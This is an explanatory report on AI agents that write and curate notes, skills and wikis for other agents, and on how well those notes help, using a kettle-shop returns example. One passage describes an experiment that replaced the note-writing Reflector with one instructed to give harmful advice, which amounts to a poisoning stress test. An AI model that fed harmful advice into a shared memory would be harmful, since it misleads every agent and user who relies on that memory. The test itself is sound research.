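# Reference knowledge that AI agents write for other agents: how it is made, how it fails and whether it helps

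## What it means for agents to write reference knowledge for other agents

Some AI agents write reference material for other agents. One agent reads documents or records of earlier work and writes down what seems worth keeping, and another agent later reads those notes while doing a job. The notes can be a list of facts, a lesson from a failed attempt, a set of instructions or something closer to a small encyclopedia. Several companies built this into products in 2026, and the obvious question is whether the notes help the second agent do its job better.

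A large language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Anything else the model can take into account has to be in its input, or context, which includes the instructions, the question, any documents and the conversation so far. The context window is the maximum length of this input, and long inputs cause problems well before they reach it. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes "context rot", in which models recall their input less accurately as the number of tokens (the word fragments they process) increases. This happens to all models, though more gradually in some than in others.

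The same guide defines an agent as a language model using tools in a loop. The agent runs a search or edits a file, gets the result back as new input, and picks its next action. Its trajectory is the record of what it did and observed during one task. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, files and instructions and carries out the actions the model proposes. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* argues for evaluating model and harness as a pair, because a strong model can do badly on long tasks without structured memory and ways to recover from errors. Notes reach the model through the harness, so results about notes also depend partly on the harness.

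### Writer, refiner and reader

For example, an online shop might sell kitchen goods and have agents answer its email. A customer writes that the kettle she received five weeks ago leaks, and she asks for a refund. The answer depends on three rules scattered through the shop's forty-page rulebook. Customers can return most goods within 30 days of delivery and faulty goods within 60 days, and the shop pays return postage only for faulty goods.

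An agent could read all forty pages for every email. Alternatively, a writer agent (or summariser) could read them once and draft a note containing the three rules. A refiner agent then compares the draft with the existing notes and removes an older one that gives 45 days for faulty goods. The notes are kept in a store, which is a set of files or a database that persists between tasks. When the customer's email arrives, a reader agent gets the note in its input and writes the reply.

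The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the handling of an agent's memory into much the same stages. "Formation" extracts what may be useful later, "evolution" merges entries and resolves conflicts between them, and "retrieval" brings the relevant entries into the agent's input. One model can fill every role, and the writer need not be the strongest model in the system. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) describes designs that save money by having smaller models read the raw material while larger ones coordinate.

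Notes come in several forms:

- A fact sheet lists what is true, such as "Faulty goods: 60 days from delivery".
- A lesson comes out of an attempt. "Count from the delivery date; an earlier reply counted from the order date and wrongly refused a refund."
- A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a whole class of tasks. The shop's might hold the steps for any return and a small program that counts the days.
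- A context file sits in a code repository and gives coding agents standing instructions about it, for instance how to test the shop's returns form after changing it. AGENTS.md is one such file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads another, CLAUDE.md, into its input up front.
- A compiled wiki is a set of linked pages that a model writes from source documents in advance, for agents to consult in place of the sources.

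These categories overlap (a skill often contains lessons, and a wiki is largely fact sheets with links), but a note is more clearly distinct from a change to the model's weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by where the knowledge ends up: in the weights, in reusable objects such as memories and skills, or in the harness's own procedures, such as a step that always reruns the tests. The shop's owner can open a note and change 45 to 60, whereas changing one fact inside a model's weights is much harder. A note can also move to a different model. But it takes up input space whenever an agent loads it, and it has no effect if the reader agent never finds it or ignores it.

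### From blackboards to products

Programs cooperated through shared writing before language models existed. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, described a speech recogniser at Carnegie Mellon University made of independent programs for sounds, words and phrases. The programs posted hypotheses, each with a credibility rating, to a shared database called the blackboard, and a new posting could trigger any other program whose conditions it met. The system interpreted 90 percent of test sentences correctly with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) traced how the design grew into a general model. A blackboard held working guesses about a problem in progress, whereas the notes in this report have to last into the next task.

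The pattern still turns up without anyone planning it. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes how ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks spent four days building an airline disruption system with coding agents. The agents kept their plans in the shared repository, committed changes constantly, and soon began using each other's plans to coordinate. When one agent marked a line in a plan as in progress, another would leave it alone. When the team made fewer commits to reduce the load on its build system, the agents lost that flow of updates.

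Today's note-writing agents build directly on work from 2023. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent attempt a task and scored the attempt. A model then wrote a short reflection on what went wrong, which they added to the input for the next attempt without changing the model's weights. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. The reflections were used to retry the same task, so these results are limited evidence about reusable knowledge.

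In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played Minecraft and saved working programs as skills for later use. The most relevant test gave this skill library to AutoGPT, a different agent that splits goals into subgoals. Each agent attempted four new tasks three times, with and without the library. AutoGPT succeeded in none of its twelve attempts without the library and four with it. Voyager succeeded in eleven without the library and all twelve with it, and the library also reduced the number of steps it needed. The skills transferred to another agent, but most of the gap between the two agents had other causes, and the sample was small.

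*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended the lessons from one task to many. Its agent collected successes and failures on training tasks, and a model then compared them and maintained a list of general insights by adding, editing, upvoting and downvoting entries. Each new insight started with a score of two. Edits and upvotes raised the score, downvotes lowered it, and an insight disappeared when its score reached zero. The model thus wrote and refined the knowledge, and the agent read it when attempting unseen tasks, with a single try at each.

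Anthropic turned the refiner's job into a product feature called "dreaming", which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported on 6 May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, agents write to their memory stores piecemeal, and over many sessions the stores fill with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. A dream reads the store and past session transcripts, then produces a new, reorganised store. It leaves the old one untouched, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates at Harvey, a customer doing legal work, rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests. It doesn't give the starting rate or the number of tasks, so the increase is hard to interpret.

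Microsoft followed in October with a preview in which its Copilot assistant compiles a team's emails, meetings and files into linked pages that both people and agents can read. Microsoft's *Introducing a team knowledge base, curated by Copilot and agents* cites early internal tests in which responses were up to four times faster and 30 percent more token-efficient. For answer quality, Microsoft relies on *Follow the Entities* by Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues (2026), a research paper whose more informative results are discussed below. Writing about a similar product in beta, Kerner (2026) points out in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* that a wrong fact in a shared memory hurts the whole team.

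### What the writer works from

A writer agent has three possible sources, and much of the disagreement between studies may come down to which one they used.

The model can write from its weights alone, as in generated-knowledge prompting, where a model writes down facts before answering. For the kettle, it could produce sensible general remarks about faulty goods, but not this shop's 60 days, unless the rulebook happened to be in its training text.

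An agent can write from source documents. The 60-day figure is in those documents, and the agent has to find it, copy it correctly and put it where a reader agent will look.

The writer can also work from trajectories. A lot then depends on whether they come with an outcome signal, meaning information from outside the model on whether the attempt worked. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a coding agent must adapt a program to a new release of a library that has dropped a function. It replaces the function everywhere, and a targeted test passes. The full test suite then exposes a new fault, so the agent undoes the change and writes a small local fix, and every test passes. A writer can draw a decent lesson from this about broad patches and full test runs. Without the full suite, the trajectory would have ended at the targeted test and looked like a success, and the writer would have recommended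 replacing the function everywhere.

The signal is often a mixture. Shinn and colleagues used exact-match grading against the known answer in some experiments. In others they used either another call to a language model or a hand-written rule that triggered reflection when the agent repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or took more than 30 actions. Wang and colleagues combined real error messages from the game with feedback from a second GPT-4 instance acting as critic. A model's opinion of its own attempt may well be useful, but unlike a failed test, it does not come from outside the model.

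### How much a note can add

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a note can contribute. Let X be the task (the customer's email), Y the right answer (a refund, with postage), E the evidence available to the writer (the rulebook) and N the note. The expression I(Y;E|X) stands for the mutual information between answer and evidence given the task. In words, it is how much seeing the evidence reduces uncertainty about the right answer, on average, for someone who has already seen the task. If the writer makes N from X and E alone, and both models' weights stay fixed, then

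I(Y;N|X) ≤ I(Y;E|X)

This is the conditional form of the data processing inequality, which *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also uses for chains of agents. The proof is short. The information that the evidence and the note jointly carry about the answer splits in two ways:

I(Y;E|X) + I(Y;N|X,E) = I(Y;N|X) + I(Y;E|X,N)

The second term on the left is zero because someone who has both the task and the evidence learns nothing more about the answer from a note the writer made from those two, even if the writer made random choices along the way. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

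Now suppose the writer and reader are the same model and the writer sees only the email. E then adds nothing to X, so the right-hand side is zero and the note carries no information about the answer that the email doesn't. Likewise, if both have the rulebook, the note adds no information beyond what the rulebook contains. Holding the weights fixed treats everything learned in training as shared background, which is reasonable for two copies of one model. But a stronger writer's weights hold facts that the reader's do not. Those facts are evidence to the reader, so they belong in E.

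*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the same inequality to messages between agents. An agent with the full context could generate the message itself and answer from it, so its best achievable error rate is no worse than that of an agent with only the message. Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require linking several facts, using three model families and equal budgets of reasoning tokens. A single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. At 500 tokens it averaged 39.0 percent accuracy, against 37.6 percent for a pipeline of agents passing messages in sequence. At 100 tokens the pipeline led by 36.4 percent to 29.0, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because the budget left no room for useful reasoning.

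The theorem concerns an ideal reader, and real readers fall short of it. *PACE* (2026) lists two conditions for the bound: the total reasoning budget is constant, and the single agent's reasoning does not get worse as its context gets longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) questions the second condition, which Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization", and points out that the ranking reverses in Tran and Kiela's own experiments when the context is heavily corrupted. They acknowledge in their theory that a message cannot beat the full context but can beat what an imperfect model actually gets out of it.

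This leaves two ways for a same-model note to help. One is by storing the result of extra computation. The forty pages determine the answer to the kettle question, but a reader has to combine three rules to find it, and a note can record that answer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case. Standard information measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. By those measures, the game-playing program AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because it started from only the rules, which are simple, yet it reached superhuman play. The paper's alternative measure, epiplexity, counts the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and computation can increase it. The work is about training data, so it applies to notes only by analogy, and Finzi, Qiu and colleagues warn that the extracted structure may not be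 relevant to a given task.

The other way is better organisation, and Jeong and colleagues have direct evidence on it. Their system, CorpusMap, builds a page for each person, project or product that recurs across a document collection, tags every fact with its source and links to the documents. In the main experiments, overall quality rose by 6.4 to 11.7 points over searching the raw documents, with 34 to 57 percent fewer input tokens on average. The same model built the pages and answered the questions, and the original documents were available with or without the pages, so the gain cannot come from new information. It could come from the organisation or from the computation used to build the pages, which the token count leaves out, and the comparison does not separate the two. That computation may not matter much for a store that agents consult thousands of times, since it is spread over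 all those uses.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) proves that when agents work in rounds on each other's output, with nothing added from outside, information about the original evidence can only stay level or fall from one round to the next. It also proves that the information increases when a round adds material that is drawn directly from the evidence and contains something the earlier output lacked. A stronger writer, a document the reader agent has not seen, or a test result can supply such material.

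### What to compare the notes with

A fair test of self-generated notes needs four conditions, with the same reader agent, harness and tasks in each.

| Condition | What the reader agent has for the kettle email |
|---|---|
| No notes (the no-knowledge baseline) | The email |
| Self-generated | The email and a note by a writer agent |
| Expert-written | The email and a note by the shop's returns manager |
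| Retrieved | The email and passages of the rulebook that a search brings up |

Notes should at least beat the first condition, which almost any relevant text might do. The retrieved condition, usually called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, is a harder test because it shows whether written notes help more than the source alone. The expert's note shows what the shop loses by leaving its staff out of the process. It also checks the task, because if even the returns manager's note makes no difference, a useless note from an agent is weak evidence that agents write bad notes.

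Compute budgets also matter, because Tran and Kiela attribute much of the apparent advantage of multi-agent systems to extra computation. Leakage is another concern. If the writer agent has already seen this customer's email with the correct reply, its note may contain the answer, and a good score is then no evidence of useful general knowledge. Reflexion's gains on question answering have a related problem, since the agent retried the same questions after a grader had marked its earlier answers wrong. ExpeL tests on unseen tasks, separate from its training tasks, which is closer to what the kettle shop needs. Jeong and colleagues compare self-generated pages with search over the sources and with a reference condition in which the model gets exactly the right documents, but they don't test pages by human experts or a reader working without documents.

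## How writer and refiner agents draft, revise and store notes

Most systems produce a note, such as one about kettle refunds, in roughly the same steps. A program or an agent picks the evidence, such as the rulebook's passages on faulty goods or the trajectory in which an agent answered an email badly. A writer agent drafts a note. A critic, often the same model with a different prompt, checks the draft against the evidence and points out mistakes, and the writer revises. A refiner agent looks up related notes and decides whether to add the new one, change an old one or delete something. Finally, the system updates an index so that a reader agent can find the note.

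```
for each new document or finished task:
    evidence = select(passages or trajectory, outcome signal if any)
    draft    = writer(evidence)
    repeat at most k times:
        problems = critic(draft, evidence)
        if no problems: stop
        draft = writer(evidence, draft, problems)
    related  = search(store, draft)
    edits    = refiner(draft, related)    # add, update or delete
    store    = apply(edits, store)        # ordinary code, no model
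    index    = update(index, edits)
```

Few systems include every line. Some skip the critic, and some have a model rewrite the whole store instead of listing edits, which makes a large difference. Tests that accept or reject a finished note would go just before "apply", and a later section covers them.

### Drafting from evidence

Theiest way to make a note with the least work is to save an agent's trajectory and show it to the next agent unedited. *Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a system that rewrites trajectories as general advice. The system drew on about 7,500 tasks from four datasets of questions and web tasks, and on some 3,000 records of software problems. A model turned the logs into entries with a fixed format: the type of problem, optionally the goal, the solution as a list of abstract steps (sometimes with known ways to fail), and context such as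 the domain and difficulty. The format also has a field for links between entries, but the current version leaves it empty. People had some influence on the entries, because the model's prompt includes examples of failures and fixes that they annotated by hand.

In one example, an agent has to work out the distance between two atoms from a file that describes a protein's structure. Without the notes, the agent used the first two atoms listed, which belonged to the surrounding solvent, and reported 0.961 ångströms. With the notes, it skipped the solvent, used the first two protein atoms and checked the result against known bond lengths. It reported 1.456 ångströms, which was correct. The notes gave the agent a rule that works for any file of this kind, whereas a raw log would have contained one protein's coordinates.

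Tang and colleagues tested the entries on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions for general assistants, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The agent solved 91 questions without Agent KB, 96 when the store held raw logs, and 101 with the structured entries. Drafting entries instead of saving raw logs therefore gained five questions, which could easily be chance. The comparison with no notes is also uneven, because the baseline agent made one attempt while the Agent KB agent made a second attempt after feedback. A version without the retrieval step still solved 95, so some of the gain probably came from trying again. The entries also did some harm, since the agent using them corrected 25 wrong answers but introduced 15 new ones.

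When Tang and colleagues removed the step that adapts retrieved entries to the current task, the score fell back to 91. This suggests that the stored entries were not much use as written, and that much of the gain came from refining them again when they were read.

They also had three computer science students write entries by hand. The students' entries led to 127 correct answers on GAIA and the automatic ones to 124. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the success rates were 55.67 percent with the students' entries and 51.00 percent with the automatic ones. The paper lists these results beside a baseline of 91 GAIA questions, which exaggerates the benefit of both kinds of entry because the baseline is GPT-4.1 with a single attempt. The automatic entries' score of 124 matches that of Claude 3.7 with three attempts, and that model solved 120 without any entries. On this evidence,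 the automatic entries added about four questions and the students' about seven.

Agents also draft notes within a single task, when a search returns long passages and they need only one line. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Search and Refine During Think*, trained a model with 3 billion weights to write a short digest after each search, before searching again or answering. The model's reward was the overlap between its answer and the correct one. If there was no overlap but the digests contained the correct answer, the model still got a reward of 0.1.

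Average accuracy across seven question-answering benchmarks was 0.405, against 0.336 for the best earlier method. The gains were clearest on questions that require linking several facts. The digest and the reward for it are both new, so the 0.069 gain is not the effect of refining the text alone, although Shi and colleagues report that further experiments support both parts. The digests are discarded once the model has answered, so the result is evidence that condensing text helps a reader, but it provides little evidence about what is worth storing.

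### Criticism before storage

*AlphaApollo* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solves competition mathematics problems in rounds, with separate agents to criticise the solutions. In each round, a solver works on the problem with calculation and lookup tools, and an "abstractor" condenses its trajectory into a short solution. An evaluator then checks the solution, using the result of running code where this can determine whether the solution is correct. Otherwise, it writes several critiques and combines them by majority vote. A summariser removes repetition and writes a single judgement, which goes into a shared memory with the solution. For the next round, the system retrieves the best entries, favouring correct solutions and, among these, shorter ones. Several solvers can work in parallel from the same memory, so each can use good solutions found by the others.

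A majority vote should remove a complaint that appears in only one critique, but it can't do much when the model makes the same mistake most of the time. With these rounds, average accuracy rose from 16.53 to 21.08 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters, and from 9.24 to 10.79 percent for one with 7 billion. The comparison covers the whole procedure, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the summariser. Like Reflexion's notes, these are used in further attempts at the same problem, which makes them weaker evidence about reusable knowledge.

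*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, October 2025) introduces ACE, a method that uses criticism to write notes for other tasks. It has three roles. The Generator, which is the reader agent, attempts tasks with the notes in its input. The Reflector studies the attempt and extracts a lesson, and the Curator fits the lesson into the store, which the paper calls a playbook. In the main experiments one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, filled all three roles, so no knowledge could pass from a stronger writer to a weaker reader.

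The Reflector gets the trajectory, any error messages or test reports, and in some experiments the correct answer. It also labels the playbook entries as helpful, harmful or neutral for the attempt. An example in its prompt comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. The agent had to add up payments to the user's roommates, but it guessed who they were from words such as "rent" in the payment descriptions and got 79 instead of 1,068. The lesson is to look up roommates in the phone app's contacts, which would help with any task that involves the user's relationships.

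Zhang and colleagues tried different models as the Reflector on FiNER, a task of labelling numbers in financial documents. Accuracy was 70.7 percent with no playbook. It rose to 76.6 with a weaker Reflector, 78.3 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 78.5 with the stronger GPT-5.1, so the choice of model made little difference. All three Reflectors could see the correct answers to the training questions. Without those answers, accuracy with DeepSeek-V3.1 was only 71.1, so nearly all of the improvement depended on them. On AppWorld, the average score was 42.4 with no playbook and 59.4 with one. Removing the correct answers lowered it only to 57.2, because the Reflector could still see whether the agent's code ran or failed.

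Zhang and colleagues also replaced the Reflector at regular intervals with one instructed to give harmful advice. Replacing it at every step reduced accuracy on FiNER to 66.7, below the result with no playbook, but accuracy was still 76.1 when they replaced it at every fifth step. The playbook thus tolerated a fair amount of bad advice as long as most lessons came from a Reflector that could see the right answers.

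### Merging by small edits or by rewriting

ACE's Curator reads the new lesson and the current playbook, and is prompted to return only what the playbook lacks. Ordinary code then adds the new entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped and harmed. A separate step compares entries by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and removes near-duplicates. This step can run after each edit or only when the playbook has grown too long.

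Zhang and colleagues designed this to avoid two problems. The first is "brevity bias", the tendency of repeated optimisation to end in short, generic instructions. They cite earlier work on prompts for writing software tests, in which optimisation kept producing variants of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", an instruction that is correct but gives the model no new information.

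Refinement can also keep the wrong details. Zhang and colleagues used GEPA, an optimiser that repeatedly proposes and tests whole prompts, as a comparison, and they print the prompt it produced for AppWorld. Under a general heading about organising files, the prompt includes a rule to put files from March in a folder for Rome, files from April in one for Santorini, and the rest in one for Berlin. This rule looks like a leftover from a single training task, and it would mislead an agent that had to sort tax receipts.

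The second problem is "context collapse", a sudden loss of content when a model rewrites all its accumulated notes. The paper's case study tests an agent on AppWorld with Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method that rewrites its notes after every task. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the same agent scored with no notes.

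This collapse was a single step in one run. In the main results, Dynamic Cheatsheet completed 65.5 percent of tasks on the part of AppWorld with that same 63.7 percent baseline, so rewriting after every task did not push it below the baseline overall. But the method still risks losing content, because a model that rewrites a note has to reproduce every line that should stay. Suppose each rewrite keeps a given line with probability 0.99, independently of the other rewrites. After 60 rewrites the line survives with probability 0.99^60, or about 0.55. A sudden collapse like the one in the case study can add to this gradual loss.

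One note at the kettle shop illustrates the difference. The shop's note store contains five lines, and an agent has just refunded the recipient of a gift instead of the buyer.

```
BEFORE
[r1] Faulty goods: 60 days from delivery.
[r2] Other goods: 30 days from delivery.
[r3] The shop pays return postage only for faulty goods.
[r4] Count from the delivery date, not the order date.
[r5] Limescale in a kettle is not a fault. Ask for a photo.
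```

FULL REWRITE (a bad one)
Follow the returns policy, count the days carefully and
refund the person who paid.

ITEMISED EDIT
ADD [r6] Gifts: refund the card that paid, not the recipient.
```

Everything in the rewrite is true, but an agent handling an email about a five-week-old kettle can no longer see that the customer has 60 days. Most rewrites would probably have kept all six facts. The itemised edit can't lose any of the first five lines, because no model touches them.

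Itemised editing has more trouble when a fact changes. If the shop extends the period for faulty goods to 90 days, a curator that can only add will append a new line and leave [r1] in place. The Curator prompts that Zhang and colleagues print offer "ADD" as the only operation. The duplicate check may well flag the two lines as similar, but it can't tell from similarity which is current. A model that rewrites the whole note sees both lines and can drop the old one. ExpeL's list of insights allowed edits and votes as well as additions, which is one way around the problem. Anthropic's dreaming feature writes a new store and keeps the old one, which limits the risk of rewriting.

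Zhang and colleagues measured the difference by running ACE with and without itemised edits on AppWorld's normal test set. The table also includes their tests of ACE's other parts. A scenario is a group of related tasks, and it counts as complete only if the agent completes all of them.

| Version | Tasks completed (%) | Scenarios completed (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 63.7 | 42.9 | 53.3 |
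| ACE with full rewriting | 67.3 | 46.4 | 56.9 |
| Itemised edits, no separate Reflector, one pass over the training tasks | 70.8 | 55.4 | 63.1 |
| Itemised edits and Reflector, one pass | 72.0 | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| Full ACE, several passes | 76.2 | 64.3 | 70.3 |

Rewritten notes still scored 3.6 points higher than no notes. Itemised edits added another 13.4 points, far more than the separate Reflector (3.3) or the extra passes (3.9). In a different test, what looks like the full configuration averaged 67.6 rather than 70.3, so differences of about three points may be noise, but the gain from itemised edits is too large to be.

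Small edits also take less time and money, since a model that rewrites has to generate the whole text each time. Dynamic Cheatsheet took 65,104 seconds and $17.70 to work through the FiNER questions, while ACE took 5,503 seconds and $2.90. Some of these savings are lost when agents read the notes. On 160 AppWorld tasks, ACE's playbook raised input from 27.5 to 58.6 million tokens. But providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and in a test with GPT-5.1 this discount covered 91.8 percent of ACE's input tokens and cut the input bill by 82.6 percent.

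Zhang and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that models do better with long, detailed notes and can pick out what matters for themselves. There is good evidence that full rewriting loses useful material, but much weaker evidence that a longer playbook is better in itself. In their own results on FiNER, a playbook limited to 10,000 tokens scored 78.6 percent and one limited to 100,000 scored 78.3 percent. The researchers also accept that some tasks need only a short instruction or a single rule.

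### Pages, links and an Error Book

ACE gives its reader the entire playbook, which would be impractical for notes on thousands of documents. An alternative, the compiled wiki, became popular in April 2026, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted a short proposal called "LLM Wiki". According to *Knowledge Compounding* (Wen and Ku, 2026), the proposal compares the wiki to code and the model to the programmer who maintains it.

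Karpathy's post offered a design idea but no tested system. Ming, Li and colleagues (2026) built one, LLM-Wiki, at the Chinese technology company Tencent and describe it in *Retrieval as Reasoning*. It processes source passages one at a time. For each passage, it selects up to five existing pages that seem relevant, and a model drafts new pages, changes to old ones, links and index entries. Code then checks the structure, such as whether every link leads to a page. A model checks the stated facts against the sources and looks for contradictions between pages. After repairs, the changes go into the wiki.

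Each page lists facts with references to their sources, alternative names for its subject, and links in both directions. For one benchmark, the system turned 3,440 passages into 5,825 pages in six directories, and kept another 6,840 pages of source digests and original texts. "Compiling" here means arranging the material by person, place or event, so that an agent reading about a film can follow a link to its director's date of birth.

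When a check fails, LLM-Wiki adds an entry to its Error Book, a file that records what went wrong, the likely cause, a rule to prevent it, a way to verify the fix, and whether the case is open or closed. For example, the model may link to a page that it wrongly assumes exists. The system then adds a rule to the prompt for every later batch that forbids links to pages missing from the index. It rechecks the affected pages every ten batches and closes the case if the error is gone.

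The system also repairs existing errors. Code fixes broken links and index errors after every batch, and a model handles unsupported facts, contradictions and missing pages at longer intervals. Broken links made up 29.1 to 63.8 percent of detected errors, depending on the collection, and malformed source references made up another 18.9 to 28.5 percent. Ordinary code can find both kinds of error, but their large share may only mean that the system is better at detecting them than at detecting false statements.

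Ming and colleagues tested the parts of the system on three benchmarks of 500 questions that each require several facts. They used F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Switching off the Error Book lowered F1 by 3.4 to 4.0 points. Replacing the compiled wiki pages with the original passages, while keeping the same search agent, lowered it by 6.1 to 7.0 points. Switching off the Error Book removed both the preventive rules and the repairs, so that test doesn't show which matters more.

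The Error Book also covers only failures in building the wiki. A correct, well-linked page will pass every check even if it lacks a detail that readers need, and Ming and colleagues report that compilation sometimes omits fine details.

Wen and Ku's system, Qing Claw, adds another source of notes by saving what it finds when answering questions. If the wiki lacks an answer, a coordinating agent requests a web search and replies to the user. It then passes the findings to a wiki agent, which reads the existing page on the subject, merges in the new facts and overwrites the page. Each update rewrites one whole page, so a collapse would destroy only that page.

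Only the wiki agent may write, which prevents two agents from changing the same page at once. Its prompt forbids it to alter the original sources and requires every new page to have an index entry and a link from at least one other page. The agent may write at most eight files per task.

The test used a 65,000-character handbook on a software project and four questions about the project's developer. The first question took 12,000 tokens. The second, nearly a repeat, took 3,000 because the answer was already on a wiki page. The wiki didn't have enough information for the third, so the system searched the web and added five facts to the developer's page. Searching and writing took about 18,000 of the 28,000 tokens used for that question. The fourth asked about an earlier period of the developer's career, and the agent answered it with 4,000 tokens by reading only that page.

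The total was 47,000 tokens. Wen and Ku estimate that ordinary retrieval would have used 13,600, and in their 30-day projections the wiki always uses more tokens than retrieval. Even when questions keep returning to the same topics, the wiki uses 3.92 million tokens and retrieval uses 1.02 million. They argue that this is the wrong comparison, because the extra tokens produce pages that the shop still has at the end of the month. That is reasonable if the pages lead to better answers later, but four questions are too few to show whether they do. The estimate may also understate the tokens retrieval would need, since it covers searches of the handbook, which may not have contained the facts needed for the third question. A false statement from the web would also enter the wiki the same way as a true one.

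### Training the curator

All the curators described so far are general-purpose models prompted with a description of good notes. ACE keeps count of which entries have helped but doesn't use that record to update its Curator's weights. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains the curator on whether its notes help. An "executor" with fixed weights uses the stored skills to do tasks. After each task, the curator, a model with 8 billion weights, receives the trajectory, a judgment of whether the attempt succeeded, and some related skills. It can then insert, update or delete skills. Each skill is a single text file with a name, a description of when to use it, and instructions.

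The difficulty is that a note's value becomes apparent only later, on other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues therefore train on groups of related tasks. The store starts empty, the executor works through the group, and the curator edits the store after each task. At the end, the curator receives a reward with four parts:

r = r_task + 1.0 · r_valid + 0.1 · r_quality + 0.05 · r_short

The first term, r_task, is the share of tasks that the executor solves, excluding the first task, for which no skills exist yet. r_valid is the share of the curator's edits that the system could carry out. r_quality is another model's score for the content. The last term, r_short, rewards a store that is short compared with the curator's input, which discourages the curator from copying whole trajectories into skills.

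The training method runs through the same group several times, with different edits each time, and compares the rewards. Training makes all of a run's edits more likely if the run does better than average, and less likely if it does worse. A useless edit in a good run therefore gets the same credit as a useful one, and only repetition over many groups can separate them.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the curator on ALFWorld, the text game about household chores that Reflexion also used. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

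| Executor | No skills | Untrained small curator | Gemini 2.5 Pro as curator | Trained small curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 53.1 | 50.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.5 | 59.8 | 63.6 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4 | 70.7 | 79.3 | 80.2 |

Training helped with every executor, including the two that weren't used in the curator's training. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a far stronger model than the small curator, yet with the weakest executor, the skills it wrote did no better than those the small curator wrote before training. When Gemini was also the executor, its skills did nearly as well as the trained curator's. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a strong model writes skills that a weak one can't use well. If so, a note's quality depends partly on the model that reads it, and the writer needs some information about that model.

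Removing the quality term from the reward lowered success with the smallest executor from 61.2 to 58.6 percent, and removing the brevity term lowered it to 60.0 percent. Training on random sequences of tasks instead of related groups lowered it to 57.3 percent. All three drops are in the expected direction, but none is well established, because the full system's result had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over only three runs.

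The curator's edits changed during training. At first it almost always inserted new skills. Later it updated existing ones more and more often, while deletions stayed rare. Early edits tended to add sections of general tips, which made skills longer but not much more useful. Later edits added instructions on what to do when a step fails and when to depart from the usual procedure.

This approach needs related tasks and a usable measure of success. For ALFWorld, it took about three days on 16 high-end graphics processors. Even here the measure isn't fully independent, because the executor's own model judges each attempt. A kettle shop could easily group its old emails by topic, but it would have more trouble determining which replies were right.

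## How the downstream agent finds, reads and follows the notes

Even if the kettle shop's store holds a good note, "Faulty goods: 60 days from delivery", the customer with the leaking kettle can still get the wrong reply. The reader agent has to find the note, open it, judge that it applies to this email and follow it. If each of these four steps worked 90 percent of the time once the earlier ones had worked, the note would take effect in about 66 percent of cases (0.9⁴).

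ACE loads its whole playbook into the input, so the agent doesn't have to find or open it. Most skill systems show the agent only the name and a short description of each skill, and the agent has to open the file itself to read the rest.

### Discovering and choosing a skill

Agents often ignore skills they could have used. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, by Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, reports that its coding agent had access to a skill containing the framework's documentation but never opened it in 56 percent of cases. Vercel also put a compressed index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, which is always in the agent's input. According to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, this version passed every test, while the version with the skill passed 79 percent at best. This was one company's test on one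 framework, but a larger study suggests the same.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark in which people wrote skills for every task. These skills fit their tasks unusually well. For a task about finding flood days at river stations, one skill explains how to download the water levels, another gives the web address of the flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting the days.

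Liu and colleagues made these skills progressively harder to find. They also collected 34,198 public skills from open-source repositories for the agents to search. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed. "Right skills" are the ones written for the task.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent must load all the right skills | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| Agent has the right skills and chooses which to load | 51.2 | 31.6 |
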